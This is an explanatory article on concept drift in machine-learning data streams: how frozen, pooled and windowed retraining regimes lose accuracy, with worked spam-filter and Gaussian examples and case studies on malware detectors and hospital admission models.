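# Concept drift in data streams, and why retraining on old and new data together can miss the current distribution

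## Data streams, concept drift and the ways to retrain

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates a predictive model's data. The term comes from machine learning, mostly from work on classification, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "fraud" or "not fraud". A learning algorithm builds a classifier from correctly labeled past examples, and the classifier then labels new inputs on the assumption that they resemble the old ones. That assumption fails when fraudsters change their methods, machines wear out or customers' tastes shift. The obvious fix is to add newer examples to the old ones and retrain on all of them. How well that works depends on what changed, how fast it changed and how much old data there is.

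### Streams and distributions

A data stream is a sequence of labelled examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … that arrive in time order, where x is the input, usually a list of measured features, and y is the label. Example t comes from a joint probability distribution P_t(x, y), which gives the probability that input x occurs with label y at time t. Researchers call this distribution the concept. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines drift between times t and u as P_t(x, y) differing from P_u(x, y) for some x. Textbook machine learning assumes the distribution never changes, so it drops the subscript.

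Each moment in a stream yields a single draw from the distribution P_t, so any claim that a real stream has drifted is an inference from samples. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, call detecting such a change inherently difficult and often subjective.

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y given x)

The factor P_t(x) describes how likely each input x is, and P_t(y given x) describes how likely each label y is for that input. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best prediction for x is the label with the highest P_t(y given x). With two labels, this is the one whose probability exceeds one half.

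A spam filter shows how the factors can move separately. Suppose the filter looks only at whether a message contains the word "prize". Of 1,000 messages, 200 are spam, and 120 of those contain the word. Of the 800 legitimate messages, 80 contain it. So 200 messages contain the word, and 60% of them are spam, compared with 10% of the other 800. The best rule is to mark every message with the word as spam.

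Now let the mail change in one of three ways.

- A holiday season brings more raffles and more raffle scams, in the old ratio. Half of all messages now contain the word, but 60% of those are still spam. This is covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y given x) stays the same. Many authors call it virtual drift.
- The spammers send less. Spam falls from 20% to 10% of the mail, but 60% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail still contain the word. The class proportions have changed. By Bayes' rule the chance that a message with the word is spam becomes (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4.
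- The user takes up prize competitions. Exactly the same messages arrive, but the user now welcomes 80 of the 120 that used to count as spam. This is real drift: P(y given x) changes, and the right label for the same input changes with it.

| | Share with the word | Share of spam | Spam among messages with the word | Spam among the rest | Best label for a message with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
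| At the start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 10% | spam |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 35% | 60% | 10% | spam |
| Fewer spammers | 15% | 10% | 40% | 5% | legitimate |
| New tastes | 20% | 12% | 20% | 10% | legitimate |

In the row for fewer spammers, the best label flipped even though no spammer changed style and no user changed taste. A change in class proportions usually changes P(y given x) through Bayes' rule, and then it counts as real drift by the definition just given. In the last row, only the messages with the word have changed meaning. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call such a partial change subconcept drift and use "full-concept drift" only for a change that affects every input.

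Drift in actual mail mixes these types. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* describes spam as specific to each user and spammers as opponents who actively change what "spam" means within the features a filter measures. Gama and colleagues say the spammers' adaptations may be virtual or real. Drift is no easier to classify outside mail. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give credit-card fraud as an example of mixed drift, in which shoppers' holiday habits are the real part and fraudsters' new tactics are the virtual part. One could argue the reverse, since a new tactic means that some purchases that used to be innocent are now fraudulent.

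The terminology is just as unsettled. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for a change in P(y given x), among them "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "population drift", but Gama and colleagues use "population drift" for something else. "Virtual drift" has at least three meanings in the older literature. Webb and colleagues call any change in P(x) "covariate drift", whether or not the labels also change, and use "pure covariate drift" for what the spam example calls covariate shift.

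### Abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring

Drift can also follow different patterns over time. In an example with a second feature, the number of links in a message, a user at first regards any message with more than 2 links as spam, but by the end only those with more than 6. The table shows the user's limit in five successive blocks of 200 messages.

| Pattern | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
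|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Incremental | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Growing share | 2 always | 2 for 75%, 6 for 25% | half and half | 2 for 25%, 6 for 75% | 6 always |
| Recurring | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Abrupt drift replaces one distribution by another at a single moment, as when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. Gradual drift spreads the change over many examples, and it can do so in two ways. The concept itself may move in small steps, like a sensor that slowly wears out; this is incremental drift. Or both concepts may stay as they were while a growing share of examples comes from the new one. Webb and colleagues write the second way as a mixture:

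P_t(x, y) = (1 − f_t) · P_old(x, y) + f_t · P_new(x, y)

where f_t rises from 0 to 1. The difference matters for a message with 4 links in block 3. Under incremental drift the limit is 4, so the message is legitimate, and a classifier with that limit would make no mistakes in the block. With the growing share, the same message is spam half the time, and no limit is right for both halves.

Many authors use "gradual" only for drift in which a growing share of examples comes from the new concept. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses the word this way and treats the old and new concepts as distinct and stationary throughout the transition. Others count incremental drift as a kind of gradual drift. Webb and colleagues show that the categories overlap, because a mixture can also move steadily from the old concept towards the new, which is their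 criterion for incremental drift. They call a change abrupt if it takes no longer than a limit δ, which the analyst must choose for each stream.

Recurring drift brings back an earlier concept. Seasons are the usual example, though Read and Žliobaitė would not call them drift, because seasons are predictable and they define drift as unforeseeable. Under the plain definition of drift as a change in P_t(x, y), predictable changes also count, but their predictability affects what one can do about them. A single unusual example is an outlier, which calls for no adaptation. A short run of them, such as one day of online discounts, falls between an outlier and drift, and specialists disagree about whether a model should adjust to it.

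### Where the idea came from

Early work on concept drift came from researchers interested in how both animals and programs learn. *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) begins with a fox whose prey is brown in summer and white in winter, and with rules for predicting rain that stop working after a volcanic eruption. A failed prediction may be noise, which a learner should tolerate, or a sign that the concept has begun to drift. Their conference paper *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986) has the phrase "tracking concept drift" in its subtitle.

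Schlimmer and Granger's program, STAGGER, kept a set of candidate descriptions and counted how often each had matched positive and negative examples. They tested it on objects that varied in size, colour and shape, changing the target from small and red to green or circular, and then to medium or large. Performance fell immediately after each change and then recovered. When they gave the program more than four times as many examples of each concept, it recovered considerably more slowly, because its counts still summarized all the examples from before the change. They thought this was appropriate, since animals with more training also take longer to revise what they have learned. But slow recovery makes a classifier less accurate after a change, and retraining on the full history has the same problem.

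They also noticed that the order of the examples matters. If all the white rabbits come before all the brown ones, the fox should first describe its prey as white and then change the description to brown. If the two kinds arrive mixed together, "white or brown" is correct. A training set that pools both periods without dates is the same in either case.

A decade later Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat supplied a reason why concepts should drift at all. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, a study published as a journal article in 1996, supposed that the right label depends on something the learner cannot observe. One of their cases is a cluster of computers in which overloaded machines hand work to idle ones. The program sees only the lengths of queues, while the meaning of a long queue depends on what kind of work is running. Write z for this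 hidden context. Then

P_t(y given x) = Σ_z P(y given x, z) · P_t(z given x)

and the left side can change although the rule P(y given x, z) never does. Suppose a queue of ten jobs means overload 90% of the time under disk-heavy work and 20% of the time otherwise. If disk-heavy work makes up 80% of the cases with such a queue, the queue signals overload with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If its share drops to 10%, the probability drops to 0.27, and the best label flips. On this account real drift is often a sign of a missing feature. Widmer and Kubat's programs, the FLORA family, learned from a window of recent examples that they trusted, and some versions also stored old descriptions in case an old context returned.

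### Five ways to train on a stream

Read and Žliobaitė describe a retraining schedule by how often the model changes and how many past examples each change uses. Five regimes cover most schedules used in practice.

A frozen model is a classifier trained once and never updated. Full-history retraining trains a new model at regular intervals on all the data so far, weighted equally. Sliding-window retraining does the same with only the most recent W examples. A periodic reset deletes the stored data every R examples, so each new model is trained only on data that arrived since the last reset. A drift detector, a test that signals when recent data or errors differ from earlier ones, can also trigger the reset. Example-by-example updating adjusts the existing model after each new label, without needing to store the data.

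The table compares the regimes after 10,000 examples. In each regime, the learner first trains on examples 1 to 1,000. In the three regimes with retraining, it then builds a new model every 1,000 examples.

| Regime | Examples behind the current model | Examples processed in training so far |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Full-history retraining | 1 to 10,000 | 55,000 |
| Sliding window, W = 3,000 | 7,001 to 10,000 | 27,000 |
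| Periodic reset, R = 4,000 | 8,001 to 10,000 | 23,000 |
| Example-by-example updating | 1 to 10,000, once each | 10,000 |

A model that updates with every example may still fail to keep up with the stream, depending on its learning algorithm. Naive Bayes, a common classifier for streams, consists of tables of how often each feature value occurs with each label. Updating the counts one example at a time produces the same tables as retraining on the full history, with much less computation, and old examples keep their full weight forever. According to Gama and colleagues, learners of this kind adapt only as new data dilute the old concepts. A neural network that takes a step of fixed size after each example behaves differently, because later steps gradually overwrite earlier ones.

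Read and Žliobaitė object to routinely ruling out frozen models for data streams. They point to large translation and spam-filtering services, which cannot be learning from each query, since a user who asks for a translation does not supply the correct one. A frozen model relies on drift being rare, small or very slow.

### Testing in time order, and labels that come late

Cross-validation, the standard test of a classifier, splits the data at random into parts for training and testing. On a drifting stream, this lets a model train on later examples and then be tested on earlier ones. Prequential evaluation keeps the examples in order and uses each one first to test the model and then to train it, so the model is never tested on an example it has already seen. The prequential error after n examples is the average loss, where a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0. If a model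 retrains in blocks, each block serves as test data before it joins the training set.

Averaging a classifier's error over the whole stream can hide drift. If it errs on 10% of the first 9,000 examples and on 40% of the next 1,000, its prequential error is (900 + 400) / 10,000 = 13%, but its error over the last 1,000 examples is 40%. Gama and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the error over a sliding window, or multiplying the weight of every past loss at each step by a fading factor α slightly below 1. They also caution that a prequential run tests only one fixed order of the data, and recommend repeating the test on copies of the stream reshuffled only partly, so that examples close together in time stay close.

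Prequential evaluation, as usually practised, assumes that the correct label arrives straight after the prediction. This is nearly true for forecasts, since tomorrow's food sales are known tomorrow. But in credit scoring, the lender may have to wait a fixed period, typically a year, to learn whether a borrower went bankrupt. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month. The latest 12,000 have no labels, and a sliding window of 6,000 labelled examples covers applications made between twelve and eighteen months ago. If the economy changed ten months ago, none of the five regimes has a labelled example from after the change. Updating a model with the correct label straight after each prediction is impossible here, and a fair test must give each model only the labels that had arrived by the time it made its prediction.

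A lender sees inputs immediately but must wait for labels, so it can notice covariate shift before the labels arrive. Real drift may not change the inputs. In the spam example, the user who took up competitions received the same messages as before, and only that user's labels could reveal the change. Those labels may also be a poor sample of P_t(y given x), because people tend to correct spam that reaches their inbox but seldom search the junk folder for messages they wanted.

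## How a frozen classifier loses accuracy

A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its accuracy on new data can change only if the stream does. Part of the change in accuracy may come from the current inputs being harder or easier for any classifier to label, rather than from the model's age. Comparing the frozen model with the best possible classifier for the current distribution separates the two effects.

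### The excess error

Let the two labels be 0 and 1, and let η_t(x) = P_t(y = 1 | x) be the probability that input x has label 1 at time t. Predicting 1 for x is wrong with probability 1 − η_t(x), and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η_t(x). The Bayes classifier minimizes error by picking the more likely label for every input. It still makes mistakes wherever an input can have either label, and R*_t denotes its error at time t.

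Now take a frozen model h with error R_t(h). Where h and the best classifier agree, they err equally often. Where they disagree, h errs with the larger of the two probabilities and the best classifier with the smaller. The gap between them is |η_t(x) − (1 − η_t(x))| = |2η_t(x) − 1|. Adding up these gaps, each weighted by how common the input is now, gives

R_t(h) − R*_t = ∫ |2η_t(x) − 1| · p_t(x) dx, over the inputs x where h and the best classifier disagree

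where p_t(x) is the density of the inputs at time t. *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification* (2011) uses the standard name for this difference, the excess risk; "excess error" means the same here. With more than two labels, the gap at x is the density of the likeliest class minus the density of the class that h chose, each multiplied by how common the class is, as in *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification Information Geometry and Excess Risk* (2026).

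So the excess error depends on how many current inputs fall in the disputed region and on how certain their labels are. Inputs outside the region add no excess error, however much they have changed. If 10% of inputs fall in the region, the excess error is 10 percentage points when their labels are certain, 5 points when the better label is right 75% of the time, and 0.2 points when it is right 51% of the time. *Risk Bounds for Embedded Variable Selection in Classification Trees* (2011) makes the same point about inputs with η(x) close to one half, for which the choice of label hardly matters.

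The spam filter that marks every message with the word "prize" as spam shows how the frozen model's error and its excess error can part ways. If nobody updates the filter, the three changes in the mail have these effects:

| | Filter's error | Best possible error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Fewer spammers | 13% | 10% | 3 points |
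| New tastes | 24% | 12% | 12 points |

After the change in tastes, 20% of messages contain the word and each of those is spam with probability 0.2, so the filter's excess error over the best possible filter is 0.2 × |0.4 − 1| = 0.12. Under covariate shift, the filter's error rises by nine points even though no better filter exists. A better filter does become available when the spammers send less, although the old filter's error falls.

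### Two bell curves that move

In *On the Window Size for Classification in Changing Environments*, Kuncheva and Žliobaitė work through a case with a single feature and two equally common classes. Each class has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the means are a distance δ apart. If the means are 0 and 2, the best rule puts the boundary halfway, at 1, and assigns everything above it to the second class. The lowest possible error is then the fraction of each class on the wrong side of the boundary, Φ(−1) = 15.9%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

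Both classes now shift down by 1, to means of −1 and 1. The best boundary moves to 0, and the best error is still 15.9%. The frozen model keeps its boundary at 1. Only 2.3% of the first class lies above it, but the mean of the second class now sits exactly on it, so half of that class falls on the wrong side. The error is the average of 2.3% and 50%, or 26.1%. For a general shift of θδ, Kuncheva and Žliobaitė's formula is

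error of the old boundary = ½ · [Φ(−δ/2 − θδ) + Φ(−δ/2 + θδ)]

with δ = 2 and θ = ½ in this example.

The excess-error formula gives the same result. The old and new boundaries disagree on inputs between 0 and 1, where 23.9% of the current examples lie. Of these, 71.5% belong to the second class, so the old rule misclassifies 71.5% and the new one 28.5%. This 43-point gap adds 10.3 points to the overall error, raising it from 15.87% to 26.14%. Given enough examples, retraining on new data alone would remove all of this excess error, while retraining on old and new data together would leave the boundary somewhere between 0 and 1.

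The size of the shift matters more than proportionally at first:

| Shift of both classes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the frozen model | 16.6% | 18.8% | 26.1% | 42.1% | 48.9% |
| Excess error, in points | 0.7 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 26.3 | 33.0 |

Doubling the shift from 0.25 to 0.5 roughly quadruples the excess error. The disputed region becomes twice as wide, and the label probabilities within it are on average about twice as far from 50%, because its far edge lies further from the new boundary. Under incremental drift of 0.25 a month, a frozen model would therefore look almost as accurate after one month as when it was trained, but after four months it would be ten percentage points worse than the best classifier. Eventually nearly all inputs lie below the old boundary, so the model assigns everything to the first class and its error levels off at 50%.

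Classes that lie further apart have fewer inputs between them, but the labels of those inputs are more certain. With means 4 apart and the same shift of 1, only 7.9% of examples fall in the disputed region, but the gap there averages 73 points. The error rises from 2.3% to 8.0%, which is a smaller loss in points but more than triples the number of mistakes.

### Real drift, covariate shift and class proportions

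The moving bell curves changed both P(x) and P(y given x). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), a thesis, does not separate real from virtual drift, arguing that the difference is not essential in practice because P(y given x) depends on what the inputs of each class look like. P(y given x) does depend on this, but the kinds of drift harm a frozen model in different ways, and some take much less work to repair than others.

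Real drift changes η_t(x), the probability at time t that input x has the positive label, for some inputs. If η_t(x) crosses one half, the best label flips, and a frozen model that predicted the right label now predicts the wrong one. If η_t(x) stays on the same side, the best label stays the same and only the probability that it is correct changes. Suppose the share of spam among messages with "prize" falls from 60% to 55%. The filter is still the best one, although its overall error rises from 16% to 17%.

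When a frozen model outputs probabilities, even a small move of η_t away from its estimate adds to its error. If q(x) is its estimate of η_t(x), its excess squared error is ∫ (q(x) − η_t(x))² · p_t(x) dx. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this link between drift and error in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*. For two labels, squared error and a sufficiently flexible family of models, real drift occurs exactly when there are two periods such that no single model performs well in both.

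Under covariate shift, each input's best label stays the same, so a frozen model that already predicted the best label for every input would remain optimal. Real models fit well where they had many training examples and may be wrong elsewhere. Suppose a binary classifier predicts the wrong label in a region that held 1% of the old inputs, and the right label there has probability 90%. This error lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 percentage points compared with the best classifier. If the region grows to 20% of the inputs, the loss rises to 16 points.

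Models that are too simple for the whole problem are especially vulnerable to changes in the inputs. Hinder and colleagues give an example with two features between −1 and 1 and a label that is positive when the features have the same sign. In the first period, every input has a negative first feature, so a linear classifier can separate the labels perfectly by predicting positive when the second feature is negative. In the second period, every input has a positive first feature, and the same classifier is wrong about all of them. Its error rises from 0 to 100% without any real drift, because the relationship between the features and the label stays the same.

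A flexible learner such as a decision tree could represent a rule that is right in both periods, but it cannot learn that rule from the first period alone. Hinder and colleagues tested this with eight kinds of learner on eleven standard data sets, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. They created covariate shift artificially by dividing the input space into regions. Accuracy dropped significantly for every learner on every data set, except for two linear learners on one data set, where the results were inconclusive.

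A change in class proportions moves the best boundary. With the bell curves at 0 and 2 again (δ = 2), the best boundary for class shares π₁ and π₂ is δ/2 + (1/δ) · ln(π₁/π₂). If the second class shrinks from half of the examples to a tenth, this boundary moves from 1 to 1 + ½ · ln 9 ≈ 2.1. The frozen boundary, still at 1, misclassifies 15.9% of each class, and therefore 15.9% of all examples. The lowest possible error rate has dropped to 7.0%, and assigning every example to the first class would give an error rate of only 10%.

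This damage is easy to repair by moving the cut-off, because the inputs keep their order from least to most likely to belong to the second class. A common measure of this ordering is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, a model tested on later patients had an AUC of 0.793, and its risk scores were spread almost exactly as they should be, with a calibration slope of 0.994 (ideally 1). But the predicted risks were uniformly too low. The correction multiplies the odds by about 1.33, so a predicted risk of 20% should have been about 25%. The paper's likely explanation is a change over time in how common the outcome was, which is consistent with a uniform error.

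### Drift that the error rate does not reveal

In the example with changed class proportions, the frozen model's error was 15.9% before and after. Anyone who tracked only that number would have concluded that nothing had happened. The change in a frozen model's error between two times is the sum of two changes:

change in R_t(h) = change in R*_t + change in the excess error

and a fall in one can cancel a rise in the other.

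Hinder and colleagues show that tracking the error is a sound guide to retraining if the lowest achievable error stays constant. Otherwise, it can produce both false alarms and misses. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* warns that detectors that compare input distributions can also raise false alarms, because changes in the data do not always affect a model's performance. One reason, shown by the excess-error formula, is that even large changes in P(x) add no excess error if they occur where the old classifier and the best one agree.

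R*_t is unknown on a real stream, but the error of a second model trained on recent data can stand in for it. Since that model cannot beat the best classifier, the frozen model's excess error is at least the frozen model's error minus the second model's error, apart from sampling error in the test.

### Frozen malware detectors

For years, the usual evidence that models degrade over time was a survey by Vela and colleagues, who tested 128 combinations of model and data set from several fields and found that 91% degraded. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites this figure but cautions that it does not estimate how many medical tools will degrade, and describes degradation as a risk, not a certainty. More recent studies report how much particular models degrade.

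Malware detection is a hard case because malware writers try to evade detectors. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They labeled an app malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. They trained detectors on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test performance without a time gap. For *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained on 2013 alone and used 2014 as the nearby test year. The table gives results for LightGBM, a learner that combines many small decision trees, on features read from an app's files without running it. F1 combines the share of malware that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

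| Test period | F1, Haque and colleagues | Missed malware | False alarms | AUC | F1, Kamol and colleagues | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the training data | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 | 91.6% | 0.984 |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 | 40.3% | 0.823 |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 | 35.7% | 0.840 |

Almost all of the errors are malware that the detector takes for harmless software. They are as lopsided as in the bell-curve example, where the old boundary misclassified half of one class and 2.3% of the other. Haque and colleagues think false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps behave more consistently over time. But Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps had shifted further since 2013 than those of malware. Both findings can be true if the harmless apps changed without moving towards the boundary.

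In Kamol and colleagues' data, AUC falls much less than F1, which suggests that part of the loss comes from a cut-off in the wrong place. The rest comes from the classifier's reduced ability to tell the two kinds of app apart.

Both data sets contain a far larger share of malware than a phone user would meet. *TESSERACT* (2018), which covers testing malware detectors in time order, assumes that about 10% of Android apps are malicious. At that share, the error rates measured by Haque and colleagues would give an F1 of about 88% near the training data and 49% in 2018–2025. Accuracy would fall only from 97.4% to 92.4%, although the detector misses almost two thirds of the malware in 2018–2025. A rule that called every app harmless would be 90% accurate.

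Haque and colleagues saw F1 drop sharply from 2016 to 2017, recover, and drop sharply again from 2023 to 2024. In 2017 and 2024 they could not find enough malware to balance the sample. That shortage lowers F1 by itself, so the dips may overstate the drift. The share of malware missed does not depend on the balance, so its rise from 1.7% to 64.1% is stronger evidence of drift. The two studies share several authors and draw their apps from the same archive, so they are not independent.

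Windows malware detectors have lost accuracy more slowly in some tests. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a detector built on EMBER, a widely used set of expert-designed features, had an F1 of 0.948 on files from the summer of 2023 and 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. *EMBER2024* (2025) reports that detectors remained accurate on files that first appeared up to twelve weeks after the newest training file. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and tested them on a data set collected five years later. Detectors that used expert-designed features remained effective, while most deep neural networks performed very well only right after deployment.

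### Frozen models in hospitals

A medical model can lose accuracy as illnesses and hospital routines change. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used records from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their model estimates each child's chance of admission from what the nurse records on arrival, and the sum of these chances forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. They trained it on data from the year to June 2019 and then simulated five years of use without retraining. AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The average error of the bed forecast grew from 2.7 beds a day to 10.6, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. A copy retrained every week had an average error of 1.8 beds a day in 2024.

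A change in class proportions cannot account for most of this. The admission rate rose from about 19.5% to 20.9%, or fewer than three extra beds a day at about 185 patients a day. The patients also changed. From January 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19, a separate classifier could distinguish new patients from those of the training year with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. Williams and colleagues also found changes in how triage priority and the presenting complaint related to admission, so covariate shift and real drift probably both contributed.

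At a general hospital in the same city, the usual measures barely showed the damage. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC was 0.875, up from 0.860 in the training years, and its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.0%. Models retrained every six months reached 85.9% accuracy, so the frozen model's excess error was at least about three percentage points even though its own accuracy had improved.

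The bed forecast's average error rose from 0.04 beds a day to 7.4. The first figure is optimistic because it comes from the period used to build the model, but even among later quarters the error ranged from 0.5 beds to 13.1. The model still ranked patients well enough to help someone decide whom to see first, but it had become a poor guide for a manager who adds up the probabilities to forecast beds.

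Some clinical models lose accuracy slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on Hong Kong patients from 2018 after training each on data from one earlier year. A model trained on 2017 data predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.878, one trained on 2008 data reached 0.852, and the best, trained on 2013 data, reached 0.881. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so these results don't show whether the predicted risks had drifted as the Perth forecasts did. Bacteria change faster than the signs of critical illness, and in *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning*, models that predict from a bacterium's mass spectrum whether a drug will work on it lost AUC within 6 to 12 months. The loss was largest for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections.

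## What a model trained on old and new data together learns

Full-history retraining combines examples from before and after a change in one training set. Unless the inputs include the date, nothing distinguishes old examples from new ones, so the algorithm learns an average of the old and new relationships between inputs and labels. That average may not be close to either.

### The label probability in the pool

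Suppose the pool has n_old examples from the old distribution and n_new from the new one. As before, η(x) is the probability that input x has label 1 and p(x) is the density of the inputs, now with a subscript for the period. Around a given x, the number of old examples is proportional to n_old · p_old(x), and a share η_old(x) of them have label 1. The same holds for the new examples. Dividing the examples with label 1 by all the examples around x gives the label probability in the pool:

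η_pool(x) = [n_old · p_old(x) · η_old(x) + n_new · p_new(x) · η_new(x)] / [n_old · p_old(x) + n_new · p_new(x)]

At a given input, each period counts in proportion to the number of examples it contributes there. When every example has equal weight and one period is much longer, that period therefore counts much more than the other.

Suppose a spam filter is retrained on 9,000 messages from before its user's tastes changed and 1,000 from after. A fifth of the messages in each group contain the word "prize", which makes 1,800 old messages and 200 new ones. Spam makes up 60% of these old messages and 20% of the new ones, so 1,080 + 40 = 1,120 of the 2,000 are spam, or 56%. The retrained filter still marks every message containing "prize" as spam, although the user now welcomes four out of five.

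A better learning algorithm would not help. For any classifier h, the error on the pool is a weighted average of its errors on the two periods:

R_pool(h) = [n_old · R_old(h) + n_new · R_new(h)] / (n_old + n_new)

A filter that let the "prize" messages through would suit the user today, but it would make 1,120 errors on the 2,000 pooled messages instead of 880, so an algorithm that minimizes training error would reject it. A larger model can approximate η_pool more closely, and a larger pool with the same proportions of old and new data gives a more precise estimate of η_pool, but neither moves η_pool towards η_new. Memorizing the data does not help either, because a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar stored example, which in this pool is an old message nine times out of ten.

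Retraining on old and new data together still does no worse on new data than leaving the model frozen, at least when there are plenty of data. η_pool(x) lies between η_old(x) and η_new(x), so it can be on the wrong side of one half only where η_old(x) is too. Something similar holds for a simple model if the algorithm finds the lowest error possible within the model family. If the pooled model did worse than the frozen one on new data, it would have to do better on old data to have the lowest error on the pool, but the frozen model already has the lowest error on old data.

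The improvement over the frozen model can be small, though. When a model outputs probabilities, its prediction at x differs from the truth by the old period's weight times the difference between η_old(x) and η_new(x). If old data have 90% of the weight, 0.9² = 81% of the frozen model's excess squared error remains.

### How many new examples change the answer

Let the old data favour one label at x with probability a, and the new data favour the other label with probability b, where both exceed one half. Assume that x was as common before the change as after it. The old label's share in the pool is then

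[n_old · a + n_new · (1 − b)] / (n_old + n_new)

and the pooled answer flips to the new label when this share falls below one half. Multiplying out gives the condition

n_new · (2b − 1) > n_old · (2a − 1)

With a = 0.95, every 100 old examples include 95 with the old label and 5 with the new one, a surplus of 90 for the old label. With b = 0.70, every 100 new examples include 70 with the new label and 30 with the old one, a surplus of only 40 for the new label. Offsetting each old example therefore takes 90/40 = 2.25 new ones. If examples arrive at a constant rate and the stream ran for two years before the change, a model retrained on the full history would not predict the new label for this input until four and a half years after the change.

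| Certainty of the old label (a) | Certainty of the new label (b) | New examples needed per old one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 95% | 70% | 2.25 |
| 95% | 55% | 9 |

To some extent, the slowest corrections are also the ones whose absence adds the least error. A wrong answer at an input adds 2b − 1 in excess error, which is 40 percentage points in the fourth row and 10 in the last.

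If the input has become rarer or more common, the new side of the condition must be multiplied by p_new(x) and the old side by p_old(x). When the spammers sent less mail, the share of messages with "prize" fell from 20% to 15%, and the chance that such a message was spam fell from 60% to 40%. The majority label is 60% likely in both periods, but "prize" is rarer in the new one, so the pool needs four new messages for every three old ones before the filter changes its answer.

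In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same average to a tabular foundation model, a neural network that receives a table of labelled rows along with each question and predicts from them without retraining. They assume that such a model, given rows from two concepts, predicts the label probability of their mixture. It follows that when labels contain no noise and both concepts have the same inputs, the model predicts the label of whichever concept supplies more than half of the rows wherever the two disagree. This is the row of the table with both certainties at 100%.

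In a similar case from their experiments, a model used the latest 1,000 rows of a stream to predict 100 rows at a time. An earlier concept returned after its rows had left this window. For the first five batches after its return, at most 400 of the 1,000 rows came from that concept, and accuracy on three artificial streams was between 17% and 51%. When the model used only past rows from the returning concept, accuracy was at least 99%. With two classes, 17% is far below chance, which means that the model was applying the other concept's rule.

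In practice, a bare majority of rows from one concept was not enough. In another of their tests, the program cut each stream into stored segments of 500 rows, and reusing these segments gained 3.1 percentage points over starting over at each detected change. When the concept changed 200 rows into each segment, reusing them lost 3.7 points, although 60% of the rows still came from one concept. Limited data probably explain part of this. If a prediction uses the 11 nearest rows, and each has a 60% chance of coming from the larger concept, that concept supplies most of them only about 75% of the time.

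### The two bell curves, pooled

The example with two bell-shaped classes shows what an average does to a boundary. The classes had means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and then both shifted down by 1. A nearest-mean classifier computes the average of each class in the training data and assigns a new input to the closer one. Suppose it trains on 90,000 old and 10,000 new examples, with the classes equally common. The pooled means are

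first class: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1
second class: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

so the boundary lies halfway between them, at 0.9. The best boundary for current data is 0. Of the first class, now centred on −1, a fraction Φ(−1.9) = 2.9% falls above 0.9. Of the second class, now centred on 1, a fraction Φ(−0.1) = 46.0% falls below it. The error on current data is the average, 24.4%.

The frozen model had an error of 26.1%, and the best possible is 15.9%. Adding ten thousand new examples to the old data therefore removed about a sixth of the excess error. Training on the new examples alone would have removed practically all of it. By Kuncheva and Žliobaitė's approximation for the extra error from a small sample, a nearest-mean classifier trained on just 100 new examples would have an average error of about 16.0%, far lower than the one trained on 100,000 pooled examples.

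A more flexible classifier does slightly worse here. Any sufficiently flexible classifier would approach the best boundary for the pooled data, which is about 0.92 rather than 0.9 and gives an error of 24.8% on the current distribution.

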